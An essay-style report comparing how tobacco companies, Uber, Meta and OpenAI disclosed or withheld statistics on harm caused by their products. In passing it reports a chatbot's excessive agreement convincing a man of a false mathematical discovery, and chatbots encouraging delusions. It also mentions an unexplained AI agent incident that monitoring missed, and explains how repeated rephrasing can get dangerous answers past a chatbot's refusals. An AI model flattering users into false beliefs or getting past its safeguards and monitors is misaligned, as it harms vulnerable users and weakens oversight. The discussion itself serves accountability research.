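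In April 1994, weeks before Glantz received the papers, the heads of seven tobacco companies testified to Congress that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The transcript in the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco Under Oath* shows that Brown & Williamson's chief executive was one of them. Yeaman had written 31 years earlier that nicotine was addictive. Brown & Williamson went to court to get the papers back from the university and lost. By then the collection had grown to about 10,000 pages, according to Times Higher Education's *Stubbing out the truth*.

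Meanwhile, states were suing the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers. Minnesota's case made millions more pages public, including 39,000 documents that the companies had fought to the Supreme Court to keep confidential. In November 1998 the largest companies settled with 46 states for about $206 billion over 25 years. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* notes that the settlement also dissolved three industry bodies, including the one that the Frank Statement had announced.

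The federal government sued the tobacco companies in 1999 under a racketeering law written mainly for organised crime. In 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had "lied, misrepresented, and deceived the American public" for more than 50 years. She wrote that their lawyers had "played an absolutely central role" (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). The companies appealed on points of law but didn't challenge any of her 4,000 findings of fact.

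### Whether concealment paid

Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, but none collected damages until 2001. By 2005 the companies had paid seven plaintiffs a total of $115 million.

The 1998 settlement was far larger, averaging $8.24 billion a year. But Americans were buying roughly 20 billion packs a year, so it came to about 41 cents a pack. The biggest companies raised their prices by 45 cents a pack when they signed, passing most of the cost on to smokers.

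The 44-year delay between the Frank Statement and the settlement was also valuable to the companies. At 5% interest, a company that has to pay $1 in 44 years needs to set aside only 12 cents today. By the time of the settlement, the executives who signed the advertisement had long since stopped running the companies.

The racketeering judgment cost the companies little. The government had asked for $280 billion in past profits, but an appeals court barred that claim, according to California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies*. Kessler imposed no fine. One financial analyst called the decision a complete win "from a business perspective", as CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks* reported. Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrective advertisements, but they appealed for years, and the advertisements did not run until 2017 and 2018,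 according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

All this makes concealment look very profitable, though it is impossible to say how profitable, because nobody knows what the cigarette companies would have earned if they had been candid. The companies also had advantages in court besides concealment. Jurors often blamed smokers for their own choices, and the warnings that Congress required on packs from 1966 made it easier to argue that smokers knew the risk. Guardino and Daynard add that the companies' aggressive tactics drove many plaintiffs to give up before trial.

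Very few smokers sued tobacco companies. In 2002, a Los Angeles jury calculated that only one in 28,000 Californians with a tobacco-related disease ever did. According to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*, the jury multiplied a typical award of $1 million by 28,000 and ordered Philip Morris to pay $28 billion in punitive damages. The judge cut this to $28 million. Because so few smokers sued, even an honest company might have paid little in damages.

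The $206 billion cannot all be attributed to concealment. The states were suing over medical costs, and the same cigarettes would have caused some of those costs even if the companies had been candid about the harm.

Concealment made some later lawsuits more expensive for the companies. In 1999 a Florida jury found that they had conspired to hide the health effects of smoking. The state's supreme court later let thousands of smokers rely on that jury's findings in their own cases without having to prove the conspiracy again. Plaintiffs won 71 of the 105 such trials between 2009 and 2013, according to the *History of Tobacco Product Litigation* by HHS, the US health department. *Perspective on Cancer Control* reports that a Canadian appeals court upheld C$13.5 billion in damages in 2019, and that the companies responded by seeking protection from their creditors.

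Based on these sums, I think concealment was very profitable for the people who owned and ran the companies between the 1950s and the 1980s, and that later shareholders and smokers paid part of the cost.

### Accurate tar figures that misled smokers

The industry did not keep every number secret. From 1967 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, oversaw a standard test of the tar and nicotine in each brand. A machine took one two-second puff of fixed size every minute, and a filter trapped the tar. The results were public and precise, so anyone could compare brands.

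Manufacturers could lower the machine's reading by putting tiny holes in the filter, which let in air and diluted the smoke. Smokers covered the holes with their fingers or lips, which the machine never did. They also wanted a certain amount of nicotine, so they took bigger puffs and inhaled more deeply.

Suppose the testing machine takes ten puffs from a regular cigarette and collects 1.5 milligrams of tar from each, or 15 in total. It collects 0.5 milligrams a puff from a "light" cigarette, or 5 in total. A smoker who covers some of the light cigarette's filter holes might get 1 milligram from a puff of the same size, and 1.4 from a puff 40% bigger. Ten of the bigger puffs deliver 14 milligrams, almost as much as the regular cigarette, although the light cigarette's published figure is a third of the regular one's.

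Many smokers switched to light brands because they thought these were safer, and some might otherwise have quit. In a large American Cancer Society study, men who smoked very low-tar brands had the same lung cancer risk as men who smoked medium-tar ones. Kessler found that the companies had known for decades that low-tar cigarettes did not meaningfully reduce risk.

R.J. Reynolds (2010) argued in its petition to the Supreme Court that "light" and "low-tar" accurately summarised what smoking machines had measured. That was true, but it didn't help smokers, because the tar figure was only a test score. A statistic on harm in deployment would have counted lung cancers among the people who smoked each brand.

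A chatbot's test scores could be accurate and still mislead in the same way. Suppose a chatbot refuses 99% of dangerous requests in a standard test that asks each question once. A real user can rephrase the question and try again. If every attempt has the same 1% chance of success, a user who tries 50 times has about a 40% chance of getting a dangerous answer.

### Compulsory reporting since 2009

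The FTC withdrew its support for the machine test in 2008. A year later Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act, which gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authority over cigarettes. The Act banned words such as "light" and "mild" unless the FDA approved them. Companies replaced the words with colours, so Marlboro Lights became Marlboro Gold.

The Act also made companies report the harmful substances in each brand. In 2012 the FDA listed 93 of them, but at first it asked for data on only about 20, partly because laboratories weren't ready to test for the rest. The agency uses the data when it decides whether companies may sell new products.

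Smokers have benefited much less. The law required the FDA to publish the amounts for each brand in a form that ordinary people would understand and not find misleading. The FDA missed its deadline by years. The task is hard because a smoker who sees a lower number may well conclude that the brand is safer, which is also why the tar figures failed.

The Act also addresses concealment more directly, by requiring companies to give the FDA their new internal documents on the health effects of tobacco without waiting for a lawsuit. This could discourage companies from researching those effects, as Polinsky and Shavell's model predicts for any duty to disclose.

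### How far the comparison with AI holds

In 1964 the Surgeon General's committee reported that the average male smoker had nine to ten times a non-smoker's risk of lung cancer. No comparable figure exists for any chatbot harm. Suicide and delusions have many causes, and fraud was common before chatbots. An AI developer's internal count of such cases is therefore less damning than the tobacco companies' internal papers were, but the harm is also harder for outsiders to prove without that count.

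Researchers outside the tobacco industry proved the danger of smoking by asking lung cancer patients whether they smoked and by recording deaths in large groups of smokers. The companies could hide their laboratory work on nicotine but not these deaths. Much of the evidence of harm from chatbots is in private conversations that only the developer can search, so AI developers could conceal harm more effectively than tobacco companies did.

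An AI developer should have less to lose from candour than a cigarette company did. A fully honest cigarette company would have had to advise its customers to stop buying its main product. A developer that finds its chatbot encouraging delusions can retrain it and keep selling it, and most users get something useful from it in the meantime. Still, companies can easily exaggerate such benefits. The Frank Statement, for example, credited tobacco with 300 years of "solace, relaxation, and enjoyment".

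Internal information also comes out much faster now. Yeaman's memo stayed secret for about 31 years. Adam Raine's parents cited OpenAI's own counts of his flagged messages four months after his death. Even tobacco companies can no longer rely on decades of secrecy. *Keep it a secret* (Braznell, Laurence and colleagues, 2024) studied 24 leaked documents from Philip Morris International and its Japanese affiliate, the newest only four years old. Concealment saves a company much less if it delays a payment by only three years. At 5% interest, the company needs 86 cents today to cover $1 due in three years, compared with 12 cents for $1 due in 44 years.

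There are good reasons to reject the comparison altogether. Cigarettes harm people who use them as intended, while most conversations with a chatbot harm nobody. OpenAI's lawyers compare those conversations to books and video games, which the law treats very differently from cigarettes. Kessler's judgment also rested on proof that executives made statements they knew to be false, and no court has found that an AI developer did this. There is also no evidence that AI developers made a pact like the one in 1953. OpenAI voluntarily published alarming figures, which no cigarette company did. If the public treats such figures as a confession, other developers will have another reason not to publish theirs.

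These are strong objections to calling AI developers the new tobacco companies, but weaker reasons to trust them, because for decades most of the evidence that the tobacco companies were lying was in files that outsiders couldn't read. The eight attorneys general who sued OpenAI in October 2026 allege that it, too, reassured the public despite warnings from inside the company. Discovery in those cases may show whether the allegations are true.

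## Reputation, rivals and regulators as reasons to publish or stay silent

Courts forced tobacco companies to release their research. Other companies have published unflattering figures without a court order, usually under pressure from customers, staff, competitors or regulators. The same pressures can lead a company to stay silent.

### Transparency reports on government requests

In April 2010, weeks after it stopped censoring its Chinese search engine, Google began publishing how often each government asked it for users' data or told it to remove content. Twitter started a similar report in 2012 and Microsoft in early 2013.

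These transparency reports became common after June 2013, when Edward Snowden leaked documents about surveillance by America's National Security Agency. Some suggested that the agency collected data directly from the servers of Google, Facebook, Apple and others. The companies denied it, and wanted to show that the government asked about only a small share of their users. Facebook, Yahoo and Apple published their first reports within six months. Several companies went to court for permission to publish how many secret national security requests they received, and in January 2014 the government let them report the numbers in broad ranges, such as 0 to 999.

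The companies were responding to a scandal and had foreign business customers who might move their data elsewhere. As more of them published reports, a company without one began to look as if it had something to hide, much as the theory of unravelling predicts. It helped that they all counted roughly the same thing.

Publication became less regular once the alarm had passed. Twitter had published reports regularly for a decade, but after Elon Musk bought it in October 2022, it released no full report until September 2024.

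Transparency reports count what governments do, and a long list of government demands makes Google look like a defender of its users. Companies are generally quicker to count harm done by others than harm done by their own products. OpenAI's reports on fraudsters and foreign operatives fit this pattern, as do its referrals to police. Its October 2025 figures partly fit too, because they included a rate of distress among users but no rate of faulty responses by the chatbot.

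Part of the explanation may be innocent, because a company automatically has a record of any account it bans, but someone has to judge whether a chatbot's answer was bad. There are also exceptions, such as the study of Claude by Sharma and colleagues.

### Uber's first safety report

Uber's voluntary disclosure is unusually well documented because lawsuits later revealed the internal arguments over what to publish. In 2017 a series of scandals, including allegations of sexual harassment in its offices, led its co-founder to step down as chief executive. His successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, promised transparency. In 2018 Uber stopped forcing people with sexual assault claims into arbitration, a private alternative to court, and announced that it would publish safety statistics.

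Uber published its first safety report on 5 December 2019, after it had sold shares to the public. Steel (2025) points out this order of events in *Uber's Festering Sexual Assault Problem*, a New York Times investigation, but the timing doesn't prove that Uber delayed the report for investors' sake. According to Uber's *2017-2018 US Safety Report* (2019), preparing the report took 21 months and included a review of hundreds of thousands of customer support requests.

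To decide what to count, Uber first developed a classification of sexual misconduct with the National Sexual Violence Resource Center and the Urban Institute, a research organisation. It had 21 categories, ranging from staring to rape, and Uber published figures for five of them.

| Reported act, without consent | Frequency, 2017–18 |
|---|---|
| Touching a sexual body part | 1 in 800,000 trips |
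| Kissing a non-sexual body part | 1 in 2 million trips |
| Kissing a sexual body part | 1 in 3 million trips |
| Attempted sexual penetration | 1 in 4 million trips |
| Sexual penetration | 1 in 5 million trips |

Uber included uncorroborated reports in these categories, and when a description was vague, it chose the most severe category that might apply. It also counted assaults between people the app had paired that happened up to 48 hours after their trip. RALIANCE (2019), an organisation that works against sexual violence, and the Urban Institute checked two samples of reports to see whether they agreed with how Uber's staff had classified them.

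The total was 5,981 reports over the two years, or about one in every 385,000 of the 2.3 billion Uber trips Americans took, according to an NPR story carried by KQED. Whether the rate is given per trip or per person matters a great deal for drivers, who take far more trips than any passenger. Passengers made 56% of the claims and drivers most of the rest, according to Fortune (2019). If drivers made all of the remaining 44%, about one in 290 drivers who gave 3,000 rides a year would report one of these assaults each year. The risk is presumably higher for women who drive.

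### Praise and headlines

Karen Baker, who ran the National Sexual Violence Resource Center, called Uber's first safety report "a bold step" in its foreword, though her organisation had spent two years working with Uber on the classification. New America's *Breaking Down Uber's First Safety Transparency Report*, a more independent assessment, also called it an important step forward. But the think tank wanted Uber to cover more regions and services, and to publish what it did after each reported incident.

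Uber's chief lawyer, Tony West, wrote in the report that most companies avoid the subject because it risks "negative headlines and public criticism". The report did draw negative headlines, such as Axios' *Uber's first ever safety report cites 6,000 sex assaults in 2 years* (2019), although the article also noted how rare the incidents were. According to the Associated Press, Khosrowshahi predicted that many people would be surprised by their rarity and that others would "understandably think they're still too common".

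Uber could show that its rate of crash deaths per mile was about half the national average, though it conceded that its drivers are screened and its cars are newer. Readers had no similar benchmark for its sexual assault figure, because taxi companies didn't publish theirs. A rival with a worse record could therefore look safer by publishing nothing. This disadvantage of publishing before one's rivals is called the first-mover penalty.

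### California's demand for names

Two weeks after Uber published its report, Robert Mason, an administrative law judge at California's ride-hailing regulator, ordered it to supply much more information. The order covered the date, place and circumstances of every sexual assault and misconduct incident in the state from 2017 to 2019, the names and contact details of witnesses (including victims), and the names of the employees who had written the report. In January 2020 he let Uber file the incident details under seal, so the public wouldn't see them.

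Uber gave the regulator a count, 1,243 of the 5,981 reports, but refused to supply the names, even under seal. *Presiding Officer's Decision of ALJ Mason* (Mason, 2020) fined the company $59,085,000 and threatened to suspend its permits, but also let it use code numbers in place of victims' names.

In its appeal, Uber (2021) complained that the regulator had demanded the data from "Uber, and only Uber" because it had published a report that no law required. It also objected that Mason had taken almost 11 months to allow anonymous data and had then fined the company for the delay. In his decision, Mason rejected the first complaint, stating that he "did not punish Uber for publishing", according to TaxiPoint's *Uber ordered to pay $59million fine over sexual assault data*.

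Mason fined Uber because it disobeyed his order, but he issued the order because Uber had published its figures. A competitor that did not publish its figures received no such order. An executive at another company could reasonably conclude that publishing a total is likely to make regulators demand all the details behind it.

Uber eventually settled for much less, agreeing to pay a $150,000 penalty and $9 million towards a victims' fund and industry-wide safety and reporting standards, according to Claims Journal's *Uber to Share Sexual Assault Claims Data on Website* (2021). The California Public Utilities Commission (2021) approved the settlement that December. Under the terms GovTech reported, Uber also handed over the data on past incidents without details that could identify victims.

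### The reports Uber left out

Uber's second report, covering 2019 and 2020, listed 3,824 reports in the same five categories, at a rate 38% lower than in the first, according to Fortune (2022). Uber cautioned that the pandemic might explain part of the fall. A third report brought the 2017–2022 total to 12,522.

In August 2025 Steel revealed from sealed court records that 400,181 Uber trips in the United States had led to reports of sexual assault or sexual misconduct over those six years. That is about one report every eight minutes and 32 times the published total.

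The two figures measure different things. Nilles (2025), Uber's head of safety for the Americas, argued in the company's reply, *Uber's record on safety is clear*, that most of the 400,181 reports concerned flirting, staring, inappropriate language and similar behaviour. Nilles added that most were unaudited and that some people lie to get refunds. Even the larger figure is only 0.006% of 6.3 billion trips.

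But Nilles told Steel that about 75% of the reports were "less serious". The remaining 100,000 or so are eight times the number Uber had published. The omitted categories included masturbation and threats of sexual violence, which few passengers would consider minor.

Uber said it omitted the other categories because people classify the five published ones most consistently. That is a real statistical concern, but Uber could have published the others with a warning, as it had done with a favourable number in 2019. Its first safety report included an unaudited estimate that the rate of serious assaults had fallen by a further 17% to 20% in early 2019, with a disclaimer that the figure might change.

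Uber also left out when assaults tend to happen, though its own analysts had found that they cluster late at night, at weekends and after pickups near bars. According to one internal presentation, publishing trends by day and time could have "serious business implications", including fewer users at peak times. Nilles gave Steel another reason, that frightened passengers might drive drunk or walk home instead. This worry is plausible, and the presentation doesn't prove that money decided the matter, but it shows that Uber considered a commercial reason that it didn't mention to the public.

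The omitted information would also have drawn attention to Uber's own decisions. By 2022 Uber was using software nationwide to estimate the risk of pairing a particular driver and passenger. An early version tested in Los Angeles had predicted 15% of sexual assaults on basic Uber trips. According to an internal document from 2024, the system still sent out trips it had identified as high-risk. Nilles credits the software with cutting reports of assault and misconduct by 10%, and says it can't reliably predict what will happen on a single trip. Still, a count of assaults on trips Uber had scored as risky would be far better evidence about the company than a count of all assaults, which Uber attributes to a "deeply ingrained" problem in society.

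### The trials

By 2025 more than 3,000 passengers had sued Uber over alleged sexual assault or harassment. Uber won a case in California state court that year. In February 2026 a federal jury in Phoenix awarded $8.5 million to a woman who said her driver had raped her when she was 19, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Jury Awards $8.5 Million Damages in Sexual Assault Case* (2026). Uber said it would appeal.

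The jury held Uber responsible because the driver appeared to be acting for the company, but it rejected the claims of negligence and defective design and the request for punitive damages, according to Daily Journal's *Uber liable in first sexual-assault MDL bellwether; jury awards $8.5M* (2026). This basis for liability has nothing to do with how many assaults Uber has counted, so the verdict is no evidence that publishing the safety reports was a legal mistake.

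In April a jury in Charlotte awarded $5,000 to an Uber passenger whose driver had grabbed her inner thigh (McAvoy, 2026, *Uber hit with $5,000 jury verdict for driver’s creepy behavior*). Uber settled the next federal test case just before opening statements (Law360, *Uber Settles Bellwether In Sex Assault MDL Before Trial*).

Ending forced arbitration probably hurt Uber more than publishing its statistics did. It let passengers sue in open court, and those suits produced the documents behind Steel's investigation. Nilles writes that Uber understood then that this could lead to mass lawsuits.

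### What a company can gain by publishing

Uber published its report in response to a scandal, but a company may also publish to discourage regulation, though the evidence that this works is mixed. The United States still has no federal requirement to report assaults on ride-hailing trips, and Uber's voluntary reports may have weakened the case for one. In California, however, publishing drew the regulator's attention. None of the internal documents that Steel describes shows that Uber published to prevent a law.

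Publishing first also lets a company choose the measure by which people judge its competitors. Uber made its classification free to use and urged airlines, hotels and taxi companies to publish too. Lyft, its main American competitor, later released figures of its own. GAO's *Rideshare and Taxi Safety* (2026), a report by the US Congress's investigative office, counts 4,469 reports of the "five most serious types of sexual assault" at two companies for 2021 and 2022. The five categories that Uber chose in 2019 have in effect become the industry's headline measure. The other 16 receive much less attention, although one of the two companies reported 75,693 incidents of other types over the same two years.

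Candour about harm can help a company keep staff who would resent a selective account. Some Uber employees thought the first report played down the problem. Tracey Breeden, who was in charge of women's safety, refused to help publicise it and later left. AI developers face a similar risk, and a former employee who knows what the company can measure is a particularly awkward critic. Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, studied the million-word conversation in which ChatGPT convinced a Canadian businessman that he had made a world-changing mathematical discovery. He told Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, that OpenAI already had software that could detect the chatbot's excessive agreement but hadn't connected it to its other safety measures.

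Business customers give developers a weaker reason to publish. A hospital or school that buys a chatbot may well want to know how often it gives dangerous answers, which gives the developer a reason to measure harm, but the customer can ask for the figures in confidence as part of the contract.

### Testing the reasons for silence

A company that fears being penalized for publishing first should welcome a rule that also applies to its rivals. Uber's behavior in California is consistent with this, since it asked the regulator to put its questions to the whole industry. But this fear can't explain a company's silence once its competitors have published. Uber, Lyft and a smaller company, HopSkipDrive, all publish some data, yet as of June 2026 none had released the number of assaults for 2023 to 2025. Of the companies that GAO asked for unpublished figures, the three ride-hailing companies that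 track assaults declined to provide them, while two taxi companies agreed.

Uber has told Steel that when it publishes the figures for 2023 onwards, it expects the rate of the most serious assaults to be below the 2017 level. But by Uber's count the rate fell 44% between 2017 and 2022, so it could rise by more than three quarters from its 2022 level and still be below the 2017 level.

Companies also argue that people will misread their figures, and this does happen. Landymore's *OpenAI Data Finds Hundreds of Thousands of ChatGPT Users Might Be Suffering* reported that 2.4 million people a week confide suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT. OpenAI's percentage implies 1.2 million, and the article may have added the separate figure for emotional attachment. A photo caption also described the episodes as "being caused by ChatGPT", which OpenAI's data can't establish.

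However, a company that stays silent can still have its figures misread. The public learned of the 400,181 reports from a newspaper, and Uber's explanations came afterwards, as a defence. By January 2026, a member of Congress had cited the number in a letter to the company (Dingell, 2026). If Uber had published the number in 2019 with the same caveats, it could at least have explained the categories first.

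Whether publication helps abusers depends on what a company publishes. If OpenAI listed the exact phrases that lead it to review a conversation about violence, a would-be attacker could avoid them, but a quarterly total of such conversations wouldn't help him. Error rates are harder to judge. A fraudster who learned that software misses one scam message in ten would know that repeated attempts would probably work, although he could also find this out by trying. The argument that publication helps abusers is weakest for statistics on suicide and delusions, because most people in distress aren't trying to evade detection.

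Privacy was a good reason for Uber to withhold victims' names. Groups that support victims warned the regulator that handing over names without consent could traumatise people and deter others from reporting. Some of these groups, including RAINN, which runs America's national sexual assault hotline, had received money from Uber, but confidentiality for victims has long been a principle of their work. Breeden, who had refused to promote the safety report, was a witness for Uber in this dispute.

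Under the settlement, code numbers protected the victims' privacy and still let the regulator examine individual cases. A national total doesn't identify anyone, so privacy can't justify withholding one. Chatbot users may also object to the counting itself, because it involves software searching their conversations for signs of despair. But that is a weak reason for a company to withhold the results if it already runs such searches.

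### Why OpenAI published in October 2025

OpenAI published its estimates at the end of two difficult months.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August | Adam Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| 5 September | The attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI about deaths linked to chatbots |
| 14 October | Sam Altman announces looser rules for ChatGPT, including erotica for verified adults |
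| 19 October | Fortune publishes Adler's criticisms |
| 27 October | OpenAI publishes its estimates |
| 28 October | OpenAI completes its restructuring |

The two attorneys general could have opposed the restructuring, which gave OpenAI's business a more conventional corporate form, but they agreed not to, on conditions that included commitments on safety. OpenAI published the estimates one day before the deal was complete. No public document links the timing to the negotiations, and the work behind the post must have taken months, since OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts on it.

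Altman's announcement offers a more direct explanation. He said that OpenAI had made ChatGPT restrictive out of concern for mental health, and could now relax the restrictions because it had reduced the serious problems. Thirteen days later the company published figures supporting that claim, which showed large falls in faulty responses. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs of Mental* doubted OpenAI's sincerity, since erotica seemed likely to deepen the emotional attachment that the company was trying to reduce.

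This explanation doesn't account for the whole post. OpenAI could have supported Altman by publishing only the improvements, but it also published the shares of users in distress, which produced nearly all the bad headlines. Gizmodo suspected that OpenAI wanted to show how small the shares were. Uber had emphasised that 99.9% of its trips ended without a safety problem, and OpenAI, like Uber, may have expected readers to notice the percentage first. OpenAI may also have wanted to inform people. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, told Wired that he hoped more people in crisis would now be directed to professional help, though he was describing the improved chatbot, not the decision to publish.

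All of these motives are inferred from dates and public statements. Uber's internal presentation about peak-time passengers became public almost six years after its first safety report, and no comparable document about OpenAI's decision is publicly available.

The reaction was much as Uber's experience would suggest. Gizmodo summarised OpenAI's position as "that's not that bad", and Landymore called the numbers "staggering". Yet ChatGPT kept gaining users over the next four months. The headlines may have slowed its growth, but they didn't drive users away in large numbers. OpenAI has already taken the criticism that comes with being first, so the first-mover penalty doesn't explain well why it hasn't updated the figures.

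## Selective disclosure and the social media companies

Uber published figures for five of its 21 categories of sexual misconduct, and nobody has shown that those figures were wrong. Publishing selected true figures is safer for a company than inventing false ones, and it can serve the company better than silence because its press office can quote them. Critics find selective disclosure hard to prove, because every statistic leaves something out and a company can usually give a respectable reason for its choice.

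A company can disclose statistics selectively in at least six ways. The examples below are invented, and all concern the same video app for teenagers.

| What the company selects | Example |
|---|---|
| The metric | It publishes how many self-harm videos it removed, but not how many teenagers watched one. |
| The denominator | It reports that 1 view in 10,000 showed self-harm, but not that about 1 user in 10 saw such a video that week. |
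| The category | It counts videos that show self-harm, but not videos that praise it. |
| The period | It publishes its bullying rate for July, when schools are closed. |
| A relative change without a base rate | It announces that unwanted contact from strangers has halved, but not whether it fell from 2% of users to 1% or from 40% to 20%. |
| The general risk without the particular event | It warns parents that adults may pose as children, but doesn't mention the group of such adults it found last month. |

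The two figures in the denominator example describe the same week, if each user watches about 1,000 videos.

OpenAI, for example, admitted a general risk but withheld an actual incident. In September 2026 it acknowledged unintended behaviour by its AI agents only after outsiders had reported it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* points out that OpenAI had known about the incident for weeks and had already published the general risk. OpenAI replied that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such incidents and promised a disclosure framework within weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* partly accepts this defence, because the incident fitted none of the reporting categories in the European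 code that OpenAI had signed.

### How Meta calculates prevalence

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published statistics on harmful posts since May 2018. Lawsuits and former employees have since revealed many of the figures it kept internal, so outsiders can compare them with the published ones.

The main figure in Meta's enforcement reports is prevalence, the share of views that showed content breaking the company's rules. According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022), the company samples views from across Facebook or Instagram, and at least two people check whether the post in each one broke a rule, with a third deciding if they disagree. If 5 views in a sample of 10,000 showed bullying, the prevalence of bullying would be 0.05%. For very rare violations, such as terrorist propaganda, Meta gives only an upper limit.

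Meta's *Measuring Prevalence of Violating Content on Facebook* (2019) makes a good argument for counting views of harmful posts rather than the posts themselves. Content does harm by being seen, and a few posts reach enormous audiences while others reach nobody. A count of posts would treat them all alike. Meta has compared prevalence to an air-quality test, which measures the concentration of pollutants. The comparison also suggests a weakness. Prevalence is an average, so it reveals little about how much harmful content the most exposed users see, just as a city's average air quality reveals little about the air beside a factory.

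The same reports include a figure that is much easier to misread, the proactive rate. This is the share of the posts Meta acted on that it found before any user reported them. For hate speech on Facebook, it was 95.9% at the end of 2021, which can be mistaken for the share of all hate speech that Meta caught. If users publish 1,000 hateful posts and Meta removes 50, 48 of which it found itself, the proactive rate is 96%, but 950 hateful posts are still up.

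Facebook's actual position seems to have been close to that example. Frances Haugen, a product manager who left the company in 2021, had copied thousands of pages of internal documents and given them to the Wall Street Journal. They included an estimate that the posts Facebook removed accounted for only 3% to 5% of the views of hate speech. When the newspaper reported this, Facebook replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) that prevalence was "the most important measure". Hate speech made up 5 of every 10,000 views, about half the level of three quarters earlier. Prevalence is the better measure, and Rosen gave the rate itself as well as the fall, but Facebook had been publishing the flattering proactive rate for years.

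### What the auditors checked

Meta paid the accounting firm Ernst & Young to examine its harm statistics for the last quarter of 2021. In May 2022 the auditors concluded that Meta had suitable controls over the process and had calculated the figures fairly by its own stated criteria. Hardly any other company has had an outsider check its harm statistics.

The auditors, Ernst & Young, gave no opinion on Meta's rules or on whether its reviewers had labelled posts correctly. A school could pass a similar audit of its exam results by adding up the marks properly, even if the exam was easy and the teachers marked it generously. Ernst & Young also warned that different acceptable methods "can result in materially different measurements".

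Meta also publicly corrects its mistakes, even when the corrections make it look worse. Its *Corrections and adjustments* records that Meta raised the reported prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook in one quarter of 2020 from between 0.05% and 0.06% to about 0.07%.

Meta's choice of comparison period deserves more suspicion. Its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), now published twice a year instead of quarterly, highlights a fall in nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, from at least 0.10% of views in late 2025 to between 0.07% and 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. At the end of 2021 the figure was 0.03%. Meta acknowledges in the report that violent and graphic content rose over the same months, to between 0.20% and 0.21% of views, and attributes the rise to events in the real world. That is at least five times the level of late 2021. Meta has changed its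 rules and methods over the years, so part of these long-term increases may not be real, but a reader who sees only the highlighted comparison wouldn't know about them.

### The survey of bad experiences

In the summer of 2021 Meta surveyed Instagram users about their experiences. The slides presenting the results became public in January 2024 as an exhibit in a lawsuit. Each user said whether each of five problems, chosen at random from a list of 22, had happened in the past seven days, earlier, or never. The sample was 237,923 people, according to CrisisTalk. The team behind the survey planned to repeat it every six months.

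The survey was also an experiment, because Meta had withheld six months of safety and product changes from one group of users so it could compare their answers with everyone else's. Users who had received the changes were less likely to report disturbing violence or trouble posting a picture, and more likely to worry about their privacy. Meta found no significant difference on the other problems it compared.

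The survey's results differ greatly from the published prevalence figures. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram* (2026) reports the survey's result for nudity.

| Problem | Published: share of Instagram views, late 2021 | Internal: share of young teenagers, in one week of mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Bullying | 0.05% to 0.06% | 14.4% of boys and 8.6% of girls were targets |
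| Nudity | 0.02% to 0.03% | 19% saw unwanted nudity or sexual images |
| Feeling worse because of other people's posts | No figure | 14.6% of boys and 27.4% of girls |
| Unwanted sexual advances | No figure | 13% |

Arturo Béjar, an engineer who had once run Facebook's user-protection team, had returned as a consultant and helped to develop the survey. On 5 October 2021 he emailed Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, about what he called a critical gap between the company's view of harm and its users' experience. About 51% of Instagram users reported a bad experience in the past week. Only 1% of them reported the content, and Instagram removed it in 2% of those cases, or for 2 of every 10,000 people who had a bad experience. Bejar (2023) told the Senate in *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* that Zuckerberg never replied.

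The 51% is a poor measure of harm, and the results for single problems are much more useful. The list of 22 problems included app crashes, too many advertisements, and the feeling that too few people saw one's posts, which are hardly harms. But each person answered questions about only five problems, so the share who had at least one of the 22 must have been higher than 51%.

Béjar's email also overstated the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who had received unwanted sexual advances, putting it at 24.4%. *Internal Instagram and Facebook Documents* (Bejar, 2023) explains that the company's researchers had given him percentages of the teenagers who reported some bad experience, not of all teenagers. About 54% of that age group had reported one, so the corrected figure is 13% (24.4% of 54%). Béjar made the correction public himself.

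### Why the two sets of numbers differ

Most of the gap comes from dividing by views in one case and by people in the other. A teenager who looks at 300 posts a day sees 2,100 in a week. If 0.05% of views show bullying and those views are spread evenly among users, the chance of seeing at least one such post in a week is

1 − 0.9995^2,100 ≈ 65%.

Some users see much more bullying than others, so the share who see any would be lower than if exposure were spread evenly. The survey found that 31.1% of Instagram users aged 22 to 26 had witnessed bullying in the past week, which is compatible with a prevalence of 0.05%.

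Prevalence also covers only posts that break Meta's rules, and much of what upsets people doesn't. When Béjar's 16-year-old daughter posted a video about cars, a stranger told her to get back to the kitchen. The comment hurt her but broke no rule. Béjar testified that when he worked at Facebook before 2015, well over 90% of the problems people reported involved no violation. In half of the cases that teenagers rated most intense, the content looked harmless to an outsider. For example, a friend's photograph from a party may hurt someone who wasn't invited.

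Meta's bullying figure, which Facebook first published in November 2021, is narrower still. It covered only cases that reviewers could judge without a report from the user, according to Tech Newsday's *Facebook Provides Initial Estimate Of Bullying On Platform* (2021). Engadget's *Meta's latest transparency report details bullying on Facebook and Instagram* noted that this captured only a subset of the bullying. The limit is practical because a reviewer often can't tell an insult from a joke between friends.

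Meta's enforcement reports have no category for unwanted sexual advances. In the survey, 68.6% of them came through private messages. Even if Meta counted them, each would be a single view among billions, so the rate per view would round to zero.

Surveys have their own errors. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, said in a 2025 deposition that self-reports are "notoriously problematic" and that Meta doesn't share survey results in general. People may misremember an old incident as happening in the past week, and those with a grievance may be more willing to answer. In an older survey, Meta's researchers offered the answer "more than 7 days ago" to discourage the memory error, and they used the same wording in 2021. It would be surprising if the remaining error explained nearly all of the 13% of children who said they had received sexual advances.

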